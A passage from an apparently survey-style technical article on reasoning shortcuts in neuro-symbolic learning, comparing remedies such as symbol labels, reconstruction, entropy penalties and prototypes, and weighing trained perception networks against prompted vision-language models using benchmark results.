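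On real dashcam images, bears recognised the symbols slightly better than NeSyDM, and its confidence in them was slightly better calibrated. The survey's summary that NeSyDM matches or improves on the calibration of bears is therefore slightly too favourable to NeSyDM.

The baselines also differ a lot between papers, so comparisons within a paper are safer than comparisons across papers. DeepProbLog's symbol score on BDD-OIA is 39.4 in the May 2023 study of shortcuts, about 34 in the bears paper and 10.4 here. Its calibration error is 84% in the bears paper and 38.9% here.

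NeSyDM's clearest practical advantage is scaling to large problems. On maps with 900 cells, each with five possible travel costs, it found a shortest path 97.4% of the time. The experiment evaluated only the paths, so it doesn't show whether the network's uncertainty about the costs was justified.

### Choosing which symbols to label

A good estimate of doubt can also tell developers where a human label would be most useful. This is a form of active learning, in which a system selects the examples that people should label. It can ask about a whole image or a single symbol, choosing the one with the highest entropy:

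$$H = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x).$$

If a system is certain about green lights but assigns a probability of one half each to "pedestrian" and "red light", the questions are about pedestrians and red lights.

Marconato and colleagues tested this with bears on Kandinsky, a dataset of simple colored shapes. They gave DeepProbLog ten labeled red squares, then let the system choose further objects for labeling. With bears, symbol accuracy passed 90% after 50 queries. When DeepProbLog used its own uncertainty to choose, accuracy levelled off at around 75%, the same as with randomly chosen objects, because it was confident about wrong symbols too. Answer accuracy was high in every case, so it could not have guided the choice either.

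This is one experiment on artificial images where every shape and color is easy to see. In photographs, a system may also be uncertain because the image is blurred, and a person may not be able to label a blurred leaf edge either. A more serious problem is that the system never requests labels for mistakes that all its networks share, because the networks agree on them. Using some of the labels on randomly chosen images can catch such mistakes. If a network misreads a symbol in a tenth of the images, labelling that symbol in 30 random images will reveal at least one error about 96% of the time.

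## Changing the training so that the symbols come out right

Labels on random test images reveal wrong symbols only after training. Developers can also use labels during training, so that the network has to match both the labels and the answers. The survey by Marconato and colleagues covers this remedy and nine others, which change the program, the network or the loss. Some of them remove every shortcut in theory, but the network can still learn wrong symbols.

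### Labels for the symbols

Symbol supervision adds to the loss the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to each labeled symbol. This rules out every remapping that misreads a labeled combination, but may still allow remappings that misread unlabeled ones. Under the simplified driving rule, seven combinations mean "stop". If developers label six of them, an unrestricted network can still output any of the seven for the last one. Only one of those outputs is correct, so six shortcuts remain.

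Labels work better when different combinations must also have different readings. In March 2023, Marconato and colleagues derived formulas by which labeling $n$ of the seven stop combinations leaves $7^{7-n}$ ways to read the rest without that requirement and $(7-n)!$ with it. With six labels, the second formula gives 1, because only the correct reading is left for the seventh combination.

The main drawback of labeling symbols is the cost. The 21 symbols of BDD-OIA have about two million possible combinations, and a flexible network could fit every labeled combination and still misidentify symbols in the rest. What the network learns from labels carries over to new combinations more reliably if it identifies each symbol separately. Pretrained models can supply labels more cheaply, but with errors.

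### A second question about the same input

Developers can also train the network to answer a second question using the same symbols. In their May 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues prove that training on several tasks is equivalent to training on one task whose program combines the rules of every task. A remapping then remains possible only if it gives the right answer to every question.

The two training sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 admit 59 shortcuts. Fewer remain if the labels also show whether the first digit is larger. The digits reported for 4 and 5 must then add up to 9 with the first no larger than the second, which leaves (0, 9), (1, 8), (2, 7), (3, 6) and (4, 5). The digits reported for 3 and 2 must add up to 5 with the first larger, which leaves (5, 0), (4, 1) and (3, 2). The two sums share no digits, so 5 × 3 = 15 readings fit.

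Asking for the product is more effective. Only 4 and 5 add up to 9 and multiply to 20, and only 3 and 2 add up to 5 and multiply to 6. But each pair can appear in either order.

| Questions | Readings of 4 and 5 | Readings of 3 and 2 | Readings in total | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 6 | 60 | 59 |
| Sum, and whether the first is larger | 5 | 3 | 15 | 14 |
| Sum and product | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
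| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The three shortcuts that survive the product are the swaps that the survey overlooks, and comparing the digits removes exactly those.

The second task worked very well in the May 2023 experiment with three kinds of digit pair. Models trained on sums or products alone had misread digits, but with both, DeepProbLog and the semantic loss reached F1 scores of 99.8 for the digits, and Logic Tensor Networks reached 98.3. Presumably some digits occurred in more than one pair, so swapping them in one pair would have given wrong answers for another.

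A second task can be useful even when it leaves many shortcuts. Suppose the driving data gave the correct action both for an ordinary car and for the ambulance, which stops only for pedestrians. One combination means "go" for both vehicles, three mean "stop" for the car only, and four mean "stop" for both. An unrestricted network then has $1^1 \times 3^3 \times 4^4 = 6{,}912$ readings that fit, down from 823,543. All but one are shortcuts, but none of them gets pedestrians wrong, because the ambulance's action depends only on whether there are pedestrians.

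Writing the second set of answers by hand saves little work, because someone who can say what the ambulance should do in each photograph already knows whether it shows a pedestrian and could label the pedestrian instead. The remedy saves work mainly when the second set already exists, for instance in driving records from real ambulances.

### Adding rules to the program

Adding a rule that excludes wrong readings has the same effect without new answers, if the rule is true. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* includes a repair procedure that finds a shortcut, adds a rule that excludes it, and repeats until only the intended reading is left. The paper proves that the procedure needs at most as many steps as there are shortcuts. Finding the smallest set of extra rules is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

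In the paper's example, a network sorts images of the digits 0 to 3 into four groups and must give each group a different digit. The data contain only the sums 0 + 3 and 1 + 2, which eight ways of assigning the digits fit. Adding the rule that the second group shows a 1 leaves two. The paper gives four, which is the count if groups may share a digit. The rule amounts to a symbol label, since a person has to look at the group to write it.

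General rules avoid this but are harder to find. Addition has none, because with any extra rule about which digits can appear together, the program would no longer compute addition. The driving rule that forbids red and green lights together fails at some junctions. The survey lists no benchmark on which anyone has measured the effect of editing the program.

### Keeping different symbols apart

Several remedies need no labels. They rely on the fact that the shortcuts networks learn often merge different symbols.

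The simplest change is to process each object separately, which removed all shortcuts in full digit addition. By itself, this does not rule out a consistent misreading, such as reading every 4 as a 9. In street scenes, developers would also need people or an imperfect detector to draw boxes around the objects.

Reconstruction uses a second network, the decoder, to redraw the input from the reported symbols. This rules out merged symbols but not swapped ones. For the parity of three bits, it reduces the number of readings that fit from $4^4 \times 4^4 = 65{,}536$ to $4! \times 4! = 576$. In the March 2023 experiment, a network learned one of the 575 wrong readings, which gave correct answers and allowed perfect reconstruction.

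Contrastive learning has a similar effect without a decoder. It trains the network to output the same symbols for two altered versions of an image, for example slightly shifted or rotated, and different symbols for different images. This is easier to train than a decoder, but there is no proof that it reduces the number of shortcuts. Alterations can also change an image's meaning, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9. In a batch of digits, about one in ten images shows the same digit as any given image, so the method would wrongly train the network to give different symbols to some images of the same digit.

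Entropy maximization looks at how often the network reports each symbol across many inputs. For $k$ symbols, the penalty is

$$1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(p(c_i)),$$

where $H(p(c_i))$ is the entropy of the average prediction for symbol $i$, scaled so that its maximum is 1. The penalty is zero when the network uses all values equally often. This discourages merging, but swapping two equally common values costs nothing. If the true values are not equally common, the penalty also works against the correct reading. For a pedestrian detector that correctly fires on a tenth of the images, the scaled entropy is 0.47, so its penalty is 0.53 instead of zero.

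### What the remedies did to the even and odd sums

The May 2023 paper tests three of these remedies on the task with four even and four odd sums. All the networks read each image separately. The labels cover all images of 4s and 9s and no other images.

These two labels are enough in principle to determine every digit. If 4 is read correctly, 4 + 6 determines 6 and 4 + 8 determines 8. Then 0 + 6 determines 0, and 2 + 8 determines 2. The label for 9 determines the odd digits in the same way. Reconstruction alone should leave only one shortcut, which swaps each even digit with an odd one. The table compares these predictions with the F1 scores for the digits.

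| Remedy | Shortcuts left in theory | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | No exact number | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 38.1 |
| Reconstruction and labels | 0 | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and labels | 0 | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
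| All three | 0 | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

In theory, the labels alone removed every shortcut, but they had almost no effect on two of the three methods. A network that read only the two labeled digits correctly would score about 20, close to the semantic loss's 21.5. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks scored near zero, so they must have misread even the labeled digits. The labels probably had too little weight in the loss. Marconato and colleagues tuned the training settings for accurate answers, which do not require reading the digits correctly here.

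Reconstruction also helped less than the theory predicts. The theory assumes that the symbols encode the digit's identity and that separate variables encode only the handwriting style. In practice, a network might also encode the digit's identity in the style variables, and the decoder could then draw the correct digit regardless of the symbol.

The equations suggest that entropy and labels work well together because entropy discourages the network from merging digits, while the labels exclude the full swap, in which the network reads every 4 as a 9. The combination still fails with the semantic loss. Marconato and colleagues suspect that the cause is the extra network layer that predicts the answers in that method, since it gives the system more ways to answer correctly with wrong symbols.

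The entropy penalty also helped somewhat on the dashcam images of BDD-OIA. It raised DeepProbLog's symbol score from 39.4 to 48.1, while symbol labels raised it to 60.5 and the two together raised it to 61.7. The action score rose slightly, to 72.1, with the entropy penalty alone and fell to 68.3 with both. Even with the penalty, the network merged all the true symbol combinations for some actions.

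### Hedged predictions and generated labels

Smoothing prevents the network from becoming too certain of any combination of symbols. Developers can build a limit on certainty into the network or penalize very confident predictions. Yang and colleagues prove that smoothing lowers a bound on the symbol error. It also excludes networks that are certain of a wrong reading.

Smoothing does not exclude hedged shortcuts. For a scene with a pedestrian, a network can put half its probability on "pedestrian" and half on "red light". Neither probability is above one half, but the answer is still certainly "stop". Smoothing may even favor such a reading over the correct one, because hedging between readings with the same answer does not reduce the network's accuracy.

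Abductive learning, which trains the network on symbols consistent with the answer, can reinforce early mistakes if it always chooses the combination of symbols closest to the network's current prediction. Yang and colleagues prove that the risk of a shortcut falls when the distance between any two combinations is set to zero, so that all candidates are equally close. Even then, the method may not choose the right one.

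*Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) reduces the number of candidates by splitting the program's knowledge into parts and introducing them in stages. With $N$ symbols and $m$ images, there are at most $N^m$ combinations. Two images of digits allow 100 combinations, but only four if the digits are limited to 0 and 1. This leaves fewer plausible but wrong candidates to choose from while the network's predictions are still poor. The supporting theorem assumes that the network already recognizes the symbols from earlier stages better than chance. If the network has swapped two symbols in an early stage, having fewer candidates later may not correct the swap.

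The survey lists no benchmark results for either smoothing or contrastive learning as remedies for shortcuts, so the case for both is mostly theoretical.

### Prototypes from a few labeled images

Labeling every 4 and every 9 takes a lot of work. If the eight sums are equally common, those digits make up a quarter of the images, or about 3,400 in a training set of 6,720 pairs. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) instead uses one labeled image for each of the ten digits.

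Their network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that every image is a point in space. The average embedding of the labeled images for a symbol is that symbol's prototype. For a new image $x$, the probability of symbol $c$ depends on how close the embedding $f(x)$ is to the prototype $m_c$:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert f(x)-m_c\rVert^2}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-\lVert f(x)-m_{c'}\rVert^2}}.$$

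If the squared distance is 1 to the "pedestrian" prototype and 4 to the "red light" prototype, the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of about 95%. The reasoning program then uses these probabilities as usual. Training adjusts the embeddings so that the program's answers are correct. Any labeled images not used for the prototypes serve as ordinary training examples.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that each training step takes into account how similar an image is to every prototype. They contrast this with standard networks, but a standard classifier's gradient has the same form, with the final layer's weight vector for each symbol in place of the prototype. The important difference is that the vector for "9" always comes from the labeled picture of a 9 when prototypes are used, whereas a standard network can change its weights until the output "9" responds to images of a 4. To read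 other 4s as 9s, a network with prototypes would have to place them near the labeled 9 and away from the labeled 4, which they resemble more.

A flexible network could still do this, so the guarantee depends on an assumption. Andolfi and Giunchiglia assume that all images of a symbol are closest to the same prototype, and that each symbol has a different prototype. The prototype may have the wrong name, but one labeled example corrects the name for all images of that symbol. Under this assumption, one labeled example per symbol removes as many shortcuts as labeling every image.

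This assumes away much of the problem, because in practice networks often merge symbols, placing images of different symbols near the same prototype. Like He and Li's theorem, the guarantee covers naming the groups but not whether they form, which only experiments can show.

The table gives F1 scores for the symbols. For comparison, the researchers also pretrained ordinary networks on the labeled images. For the first two tasks, they added more than 150 altered copies of the images.

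| Task | Method | Answers only | Pretraining on labeled images | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd sums | DeepProbLog | 4 | 55 | 96 |
| Even and odd sums | Semantic loss | 4 | 42 | 98 |
| Even and odd sums | Logic Tensor Networks | 5 | 39 | 95 |
| Kand-Logic | DeepProbLog | 25 | 91 | 94 |
| Kand-Logic | Semantic loss | 20 | 90 | 92 |
| Kand-Logic | Logic Tensor Networks | 22 | 90 | 90 |
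| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 8 | 5 | 16 |

Ten labeled images were enough to get the symbols right on the even and odd sums, while thousands of labels for two digits were not enough on their own. Andolfi and Giunchiglia reran the earlier remedies on this task and got results similar to those in the May 2023 paper. Combining reconstruction, entropy and labels scored 98 with DeepProbLog and 95 with Logic Tensor Networks, about the same as prototypes, but only 35 with the semantic loss.

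On Kand-Logic, most of the gain came from the labeled examples, since pretraining did almost as well. Its shapes and colors look nearly the same in every image, so a few examples represent them well.

The result on real dashcam images is weak. The researchers labeled all 21 symbols in 126 images, or 2,646 labels, but the symbol score was only 16. That is double the score of the network trained on answers only, but the standard deviations were 15 and 13 respectively, so the gain may be partly chance. Collapse improved more clearly, falling from 0.82 to 0.35. The network merged far fewer combinations but still misread most symbols. A pedestrian can appear anywhere in a street scene and at any size, and the embedding of the whole image also reflects everything else in it, so tidy clusters are unlikely.

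Prototypes stop the answers from overriding the labels. When the researchers trained an ordinary DeepProbLog network on the same labeled dashcam images and added more and more unlabeled ones, its symbol score fell and its collapse rose. With prototypes, the scores stayed stable.

They also tested the method with no labeled example for some symbols, placing each missing prototype at random near the average of the known ones. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's score fell from 94 to 65 with one symbol missing and to 42 with two. If every symbol had its own cluster, a single missing label could be inferred by elimination. The drop suggests that clusters for unlabeled symbols do not form reliably.

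### Searching for symbols that match the prototypes

Prototypes still need a loss that connects them to the program, and developers often have to write a new one for each task. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) replaces this loss with a search through valid combinations of symbols, in a method called Soft-PNet.

Before training, a solver or generator produces a list of valid combinations. For each training example, the method keeps up to $K$ of them that lead to the correct answer. If the answer is a sum of 5, these might be (3, 2), (1, 4) and (0, 5). Prototypes made from one labeled image per symbol, along with altered copies of it, give each candidate $c_j$ a probability. The method turns these probabilities into weights:

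$$w_j = \frac{p(c_j \mid x)^{1/\gamma}}{\sum_{l} p(c_l \mid x)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

The temperature $\gamma$ controls how strongly the best candidate dominates. The target probability for a digit in a given position, such as a 3 in the first, is the sum of the weights of all candidates with that digit there. The network then trains on these targets as if they were labels. Occasionally, the method also proposes replacing a candidate with another valid one, and is more likely to accept the change if the new candidate fits the prototypes better.

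With $\gamma = 1$ and a complete list, the targets are exactly the updated probabilities from the digit-addition example, so training follows the same gradient as DeepProbLog. The search alone therefore cannot be expected to prevent shortcuts. A lower temperature can even strengthen them. In that example, the wrong pair (1, 4) had 81% of the weight, and $\gamma = 0.5$ would raise that to about 95%. Avoiding the shortcut depends on the prototypes giving the right pair the most weight to begin with.

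The experiments support this. The table shows accuracy in percent over ten runs, first for the symbols and then for the answers. "Soft grounding" is an earlier method from 2023 that searches without prototypes. It does not apply to Kand-Logic because that task has too many valid combinations.

| Task | Soft grounding | Prototypes with semantic loss | Soft-PNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd sums | 27.3 / 5.1 | 85.4 / 73.8 | 96.4 / 93.0 |
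| Sudoku | 31.8 / 75.8 | 98.8 / 91.2 | 98.6 / 89.8 |
| Kand-Logic | – | 91.5 / 83.8 | 90.3 / 81.6 |

In the Sudoku task, the network classifies a four-by-four board of handwritten digits as valid or invalid. Renaming the four digits never changes the answer, so 4! = 24 ways of naming them are consistent with the labels, and 23 of these are wrong. One labeled image of each digit is enough to identify the correct naming, and both methods that use prototypes classify nearly all the digits correctly.

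Soft-PNet is clearly ahead only on the even and odd sums, where the test uses even-odd digit pairs that never appear in training. That lead depends on a weak result for its competitor, prototypes with the semantic loss. Andolfi and Giunchiglia reported 98% symbol accuracy for that method on this task, with little variation between runs. In the rerun by Galván-López and colleagues, it averaged 85.4% with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, because some runs collapsed into shortcuts. The two papers may have used different settings, but the gap shows that one labeled image per digit doesn't always prevent shortcuts.

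The more dependable gain is speed. An epoch (one pass through the training data) took 21.5 seconds instead of 43.4 on Sudoku, and about 15% less time on the other two tasks. Developers no longer have to write a loss for each task, but they have to write a generator for the valid combinations and a rule for proposing changes, and choose a temperature.

Galván-López and colleagues also tested the method on Sudoku with parts removed. Digit accuracy was almost the same, at 98.5%, without the proposed changes. It fell to 90.0% without the prototypes' guidance and to 73.0% with one candidate per board instead of several. They describe removing the prototypes as the most damaging change, but using a single candidate was worse on every measure they report. Committing to one reading too early also hurt training in EM-NeSy.

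Soft-PNet has not been tested on the dashcam images on which prototypes did poorly. Its quality also depends on the list of combinations, because a correct reading missing from the list cannot become a target.

### Rules written as matrices

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, change how the program produces the error signal. They give each logical statement, such as "these images show a 2 and a 3", its own number between 0 and 1. A matrix records which statements appear in each rule, and a few matrix operations compute how much the network violates the rules.

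An example of the method uses MNIST-Half, which has the four sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. One rule treats it as an error if the answer is 5 and the images do not show a 2 followed by a 3. If the network gives that pair a value of $p$, the matrix operations give the error a value of $1-p$, and the loss is $-\log p$. Labelling the images directly as (2, 3) would give the same loss. The general rule of addition would also have accepted (3, 2), (1, 4) and other pairs for the answer 5.

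The rules in this form allow no shortcuts, but the results suggest that the experiments used looser rules. On the original four sums, the method read 41.1% of the test digits correctly. Zeros and ones make up about 41% of the MNIST test images of the digits 0 to 4, so the network had apparently learned 0 and 1 and misread every 2, 3 and 4. Both shortcuts that use only the digits 0 to 4 have this effect.

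Takemura and Inoue then added more sums. The sum 0 + 2 is enough to remove both shortcuts, because it determines the label for 2, and the other sums then determine the labels for 3 and 4. The table shows the percentage of digits read correctly.

| System | Original four sums | With 0 + 2 | With 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |
| NeurASP, every valid pair written out | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
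| NeurASP, compact rule | 41.0 | 41.1 | 99.5 |
| Semantic loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 27.1 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

NeurASP, an older system that trains networks through answer set programs, did better than the matrix method with one extra sum, but only when its rules listed every valid pair. As with the labels for 4 and 9, removing the last shortcut from the task did not ensure that training led to the correct reading.

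DeepProbLog's very low scores probably reflect the setup and may not hold in general. The earlier study of bears found that it read about 43% of the digits correctly on the original version of this task, compared with 0.2% here. The comparison is better evidence that the matrix method can use extra sums than that the other systems cannot.

In a second experiment, the network got labels for every digit except 6, plus a rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. It could satisfy the rule without learning to recognize 6s, by never classifying a rotated image as a 9. The matrix method recognized 92.3% of the 6s. DeepStochLog, a system based on probabilistic grammars, recognized 97.7%, Logic Tensor Networks 7.8%, and the other systems none. When 9 was the unlabeled digit, the matrix method's figure fell to 65.6% and DeepStochLog's to 96.2%.

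Takemura and Inoue attribute their results to the direct link between each network output and one logical statement. But NeurASP also has such a link and recognized no 6s, while DeepStochLog, which works differently, did best. Takemura and Inoue conclude that the link alone is not enough and that the optimization method also matters. Their method is therefore not a general solution to shortcuts, and all the tests use handwritten digits.

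### Remedies that work against each other

Some remedies complement each other, as entropy and labels did on the even and odd sums, but smoothing conflicts with both symbol labels and answers. A label trains the network to give the true symbol a probability of 1, while smoothing keeps that probability lower. If the limit is 0.9, each labelled symbol adds at least −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 to the loss, even when the network reads it correctly. If the network gives each of two correct digits a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over the other digits, the correct sum has a probability of only about 0.81, so the loss on the answer also stays above zero.

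Smoothing conflicts with reconstruction for a similar reason. The decoder needs the symbols to carry as much information about the image as possible, and uncertain symbols carry less. Entropy maximization avoids this conflict because it spreads predictions across the whole data set, so a network can classify every image with certainty and still use all ten digits equally often.

Each added term also needs a weight. Choosing the weights by answer accuracy can favor a model that reaches correct answers through wrong symbols, as may have happened with the labels for 4 and 9. A small set of labeled images would help tune the weights, even if training itself uses no labels.

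### When the program is at fault

All these remedies assume that the true symbols lead to the correct answer. This assumption fails for the smooth-looking leaves that the botanical key gets wrong, so labeling their edges correctly makes the answers worse. Prototypes have the same problem, because such a leaf resembles the labeled smooth leaves, but the key gives the correct answer only if the edge is labeled "serrated".

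Methods that generate their own targets do worse. Abductive learning and Soft-PNet consider only symbols from which the program derives the correct answer. For these leaves, "serrated" is the only candidate, so it gets all the weight no matter how smooth the leaf looks. In the story about Benjamin, the true family relations would never be among the candidates.

Separate processing, reconstruction and entropy also cannot repair the key, because they do not change which symbol it accepts for each species. A second task with a correct program might expose the fault if the network could no longer get both answers right, but someone would still have to find the wrong rule and change it. The repair procedure in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* cannot fix the error by adding rules, because a reading that breaks one rule still breaks it after others are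 added.

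## Using pretrained models in place of trained perception

Every remedy so far trains a perception network for the task. Stein and colleagues instead propose neuro-symbolic prompting, in which a pretrained model such as Gemini supplies the symbols.

The argument for using pretrained models has three premises. First, large pretrained models can already read many of the symbols that these programs need. Second, the models were not trained through the program in question. Third, a network learns to misreport symbols for a program only if its training rewards the program's answers. If all three hold, nothing in a prompted model's training would lead it to report teeth on a smooth leaf because the botanical key requires them, though it may still report teeth by mistake.

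Marconato and colleagues give a reason to believe the first premise. They expect pretraining to work like two of the remedies for shortcuts, symbol labels and additional tasks. A caption such as "a red ball beside a blue box" is a rough symbol label, and a model that matches huge numbers of pictures to captions probably has to distinguish red from blue. They call this plausible but do not prove it.

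Choosing prompts by answer accuracy brings back the reward for correct answers, even without training. If developers try 20 prompts and keep the one with the most correct answers, they may pick a wording that makes the model output "serrulate" too often. The effect should be small, because choosing one of 20 prompts conveys at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of information about the answers, whereas ordinary training repeatedly adjusts thousands of weights.

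### Trained and prompted systems on five tasks

Stein and colleagues name two pitfalls besides the program pitfall. The compute pitfall is that training a specialised perception network brings less and less benefit as pretrained models improve. The data pitfall is that training on a small dataset makes a network more likely to fit that dataset's quirks.

To test the first claim, they compared Scallop and ISED with prompted models on five tasks. Four appeared in earlier sections: sums of five handwritten digits, family stories (CLUTRR), leaves, and rendered scenes (CLEVR). In the fifth, the system computes the value of a handwritten formula with three digits and two operators, such as 1 − 7 / 9. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the best system of each kind.

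| Task | Best trained system | Best prompted model | Lead of the trained system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums | 97.5 (Scallop) | 86.0 (GPT-4o) | +11.5 |
| Formulas | 96.6 (Scallop) | 71.0 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | +25.6 |
| CLUTRR | 40.0 (Scallop) | 79.0 (Qwen2.5-VL 72B) | −39.0 |
| Leaves | 82.3 (ISED) | 50.9 (GPT-4o) | +31.4 |
| CLEVR | 75.0 (Scallop) | 90.0 (Qwen2.5-VL 72B) | −15.0 |

Training did better on three tasks and prompting on two. The gap on digit sums exaggerates the difference in reading digits, because one misread digit usually makes the whole sum wrong. If errors seldom cancel out, GPT-4o read about 97% of the digits correctly and Scallop's network about 99.5%. To save money, the researchers ran GPT-4o only on digit sums and leaves. It was the best prompted model on both, so it might have narrowed the gap on formulas too.

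The prompted models also had a few symbol labels, which the trained networks lacked. Each prompt contained a few worked examples, such as five labeled digits or nine leaves with their shapes. One labeled image per symbol was enough to greatly improve the results of prototype networks on the even and odd sums, so the comparison is partly between having a few symbol labels and having none.

Larger models usually did better. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, accuracy on CLEVR rose from 25% with 3 billion parameters to 65% with 7 billion and 90% with 72 billion. On leaves, the same three models scored 21.5%, 33.5% and 39.0%, so the roughly tenfold increase from 7 to 72 billion parameters added only 5.5 points. But Llama 3.2's accuracy on leaves fell from 25.5% with 11 billion parameters to 17.8% with 90 billion. The largest InternVL 2.5 model also got none of the formulas right, despite getting 83% of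 the digit sums right, which suggests a problem with the operators or the output format.

For the data pitfall, Stein and colleagues added a little random noise to the images. The trained system lost 21 percentage points on formulas and 11 on leaves, while the prompted system lost 6 on each. The noise pushed the trained system below the prompted one on digit sums, but the trained system would still lead by about 10 points on formulas and at least 25 on leaves.

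This is good evidence that the trained networks were brittle, but it doesn't show that training them through the program made them so. A network trained on labels for the same small set of digits might be equally sensitive to noise, and adding noise to the training images is a standard way to reduce that sensitivity. Stein and colleagues also give examples of ambiguous symbols that the trained network read "correctly" and Gemini did not. In one, Gemini took a metal cylinder for rubber. They attribute the network's success on these symbols to memorised noise and bias. But if the test images were new to the network, it can't have memorised them individually. It may have learned how a dataset's writers form a 2 or how metal looks in its images, which would help within that dataset but possibly not outside it.

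### How well current models read symbols

Tests from the time of Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old, gave good reasons to doubt the first premise. *Bongard in Wonderland* (Wüst, Woydt et al., 2024) used 100 classic puzzles in which six pictures on the left follow one rule and six on the right follow another. One test gave the models both rules and asked which one each picture followed. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, classified all twelve pictures correctly in only 30 puzzles. When the rule was the direction in which a spiral turns, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "clockwise" almost every time.

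The all-twelve criterion is strict. A model that classified each picture correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 28% of the puzzles. The answers about spirals are more worrying because they suggest that the models could not detect the difference at all.

*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested six much newer models on 55 benchmarks in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the six in every row below.

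| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Judging positions in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 96.5 |
| Counting objects | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| General visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Identifying structures in microscope images | 23.8 | 82.0 |

The benchmarks were chosen for their difficulty, so these scores probably understate how well the models read ordinary pictures. Tools improved counting. The model first points to each object and then counts the points, which is close to a small neuro-symbolic system.

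Other recent tests find larger gaps. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) uses tasks that require looking at an image many times, such as counting the separate pieces of a drawing. In July 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 items, while three people averaged 96%. Newer models, which may do better, are included in *MarrBench* (2026), a test of classic vision problems such as finding edges and grouping shapes. Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.2 out of 100, but scored only 40.8 on the tasks with real images. All ten models did worse on real images than on generated ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions that people find easy, also reports consistent weaknesses in models.

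*MarrBench* includes a circuit board with two defects, a solder bridge and a thin trace. Gemini 4 Argon marked both, but Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol missed the thin trace. A program that rejects boards with either defect would correctly reject this one using any of the three models. Using Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, it would wrongly accept a board whose only defect was a thin trace.

To plan, a program often needs a list of objects and the relations between them, such as which block is on top of which. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) finds that current models list the objects very reliably but are much less accurate about the relations. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and Feng, 2026) reports something similar for household tasks. Its agent explores a home, builds a symbolic description of it, and then plans under rules that allow only possible actions. The remaining failures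 came from the description, not the planning.

None of these tests repeats the five tasks of Stein and colleagues, so they show only indirectly which of the old gaps remain. Handwritten digits should no longer be much of an obstacle. Performance on the leaves is harder to predict, because pretrained models still struggle to distinguish fine details and some photographs may not show the teeth. Where the key is wrong about how a leaf looks, even a model that identified every feature correctly would arrive at the wrong species. That wrong answer would draw attention to the faulty key, an advantage of prompting that accuracy does not measure, whereas a trained network can hide the fault by producing false symbols that lead to the right answer.

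### Wrong symbols behind right answers, without training

A prompted system can also reach the right answer through wrong symbols, because its program tolerates some mistakes. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* measured the accuracy of both symbols and answers for a prompted model, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, combined with an exact program. The tasks include adding two numbers, computing the exclusive-or of several bits, and checking whether all objects of the same shape have the same color. The symbol figures apparently count an image as correct only if every symbol in it is right.

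| Task | Images with all symbols right | Right answers | Right answers among misread images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, seven digits | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0% |
| Exclusive-or, seven bits | 48.8% | 60.3% | 23% |
| Shapes and colors, seven objects | 62.4% | 92.2% | 79% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two, because an exact program always gives a correct answer when the symbols are correct. In the task with shapes and colors, about a third of correct answers came from misread images. If two squares already differ in color, misreading a third object usually doesn't change the answer. Misread digits seldom cancel out in a sum, but two misread bits always cancel out in an exclusive-or.

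These errors partly fit the definition of symbol hallucination, since the symbols are wrong and the answer is right. But the program only determined how many stayed hidden, as with the blue sphere in CLEVR, and did not cause them. A pretrained model that identifies symbols more accurately will make fewer such errors, whereas a network trained through a program can identify them less accurately as its answers improve. Users of either kind of system still have to check the symbols separately from the answers.

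Inaccurate symbols can also make a model's decisions worse. In *See, Symbolize, Act* (2026), models played video games using object positions they had extracted themselves. In Space Invaders, this raised Claude 4 Sonnet's score from 80 to 150, but GPT-4o and a Gemini model located the objects so poorly that the coordinates made their decisions worse.

### What fine-tuning brings back

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model, training it further on their own task. Stein and colleagues accept that this may bring back the pitfalls, but expect less harm because the model is already capable when fine-tuning begins. They see fine-tuning as a middle ground that will often be better than prompting alone.

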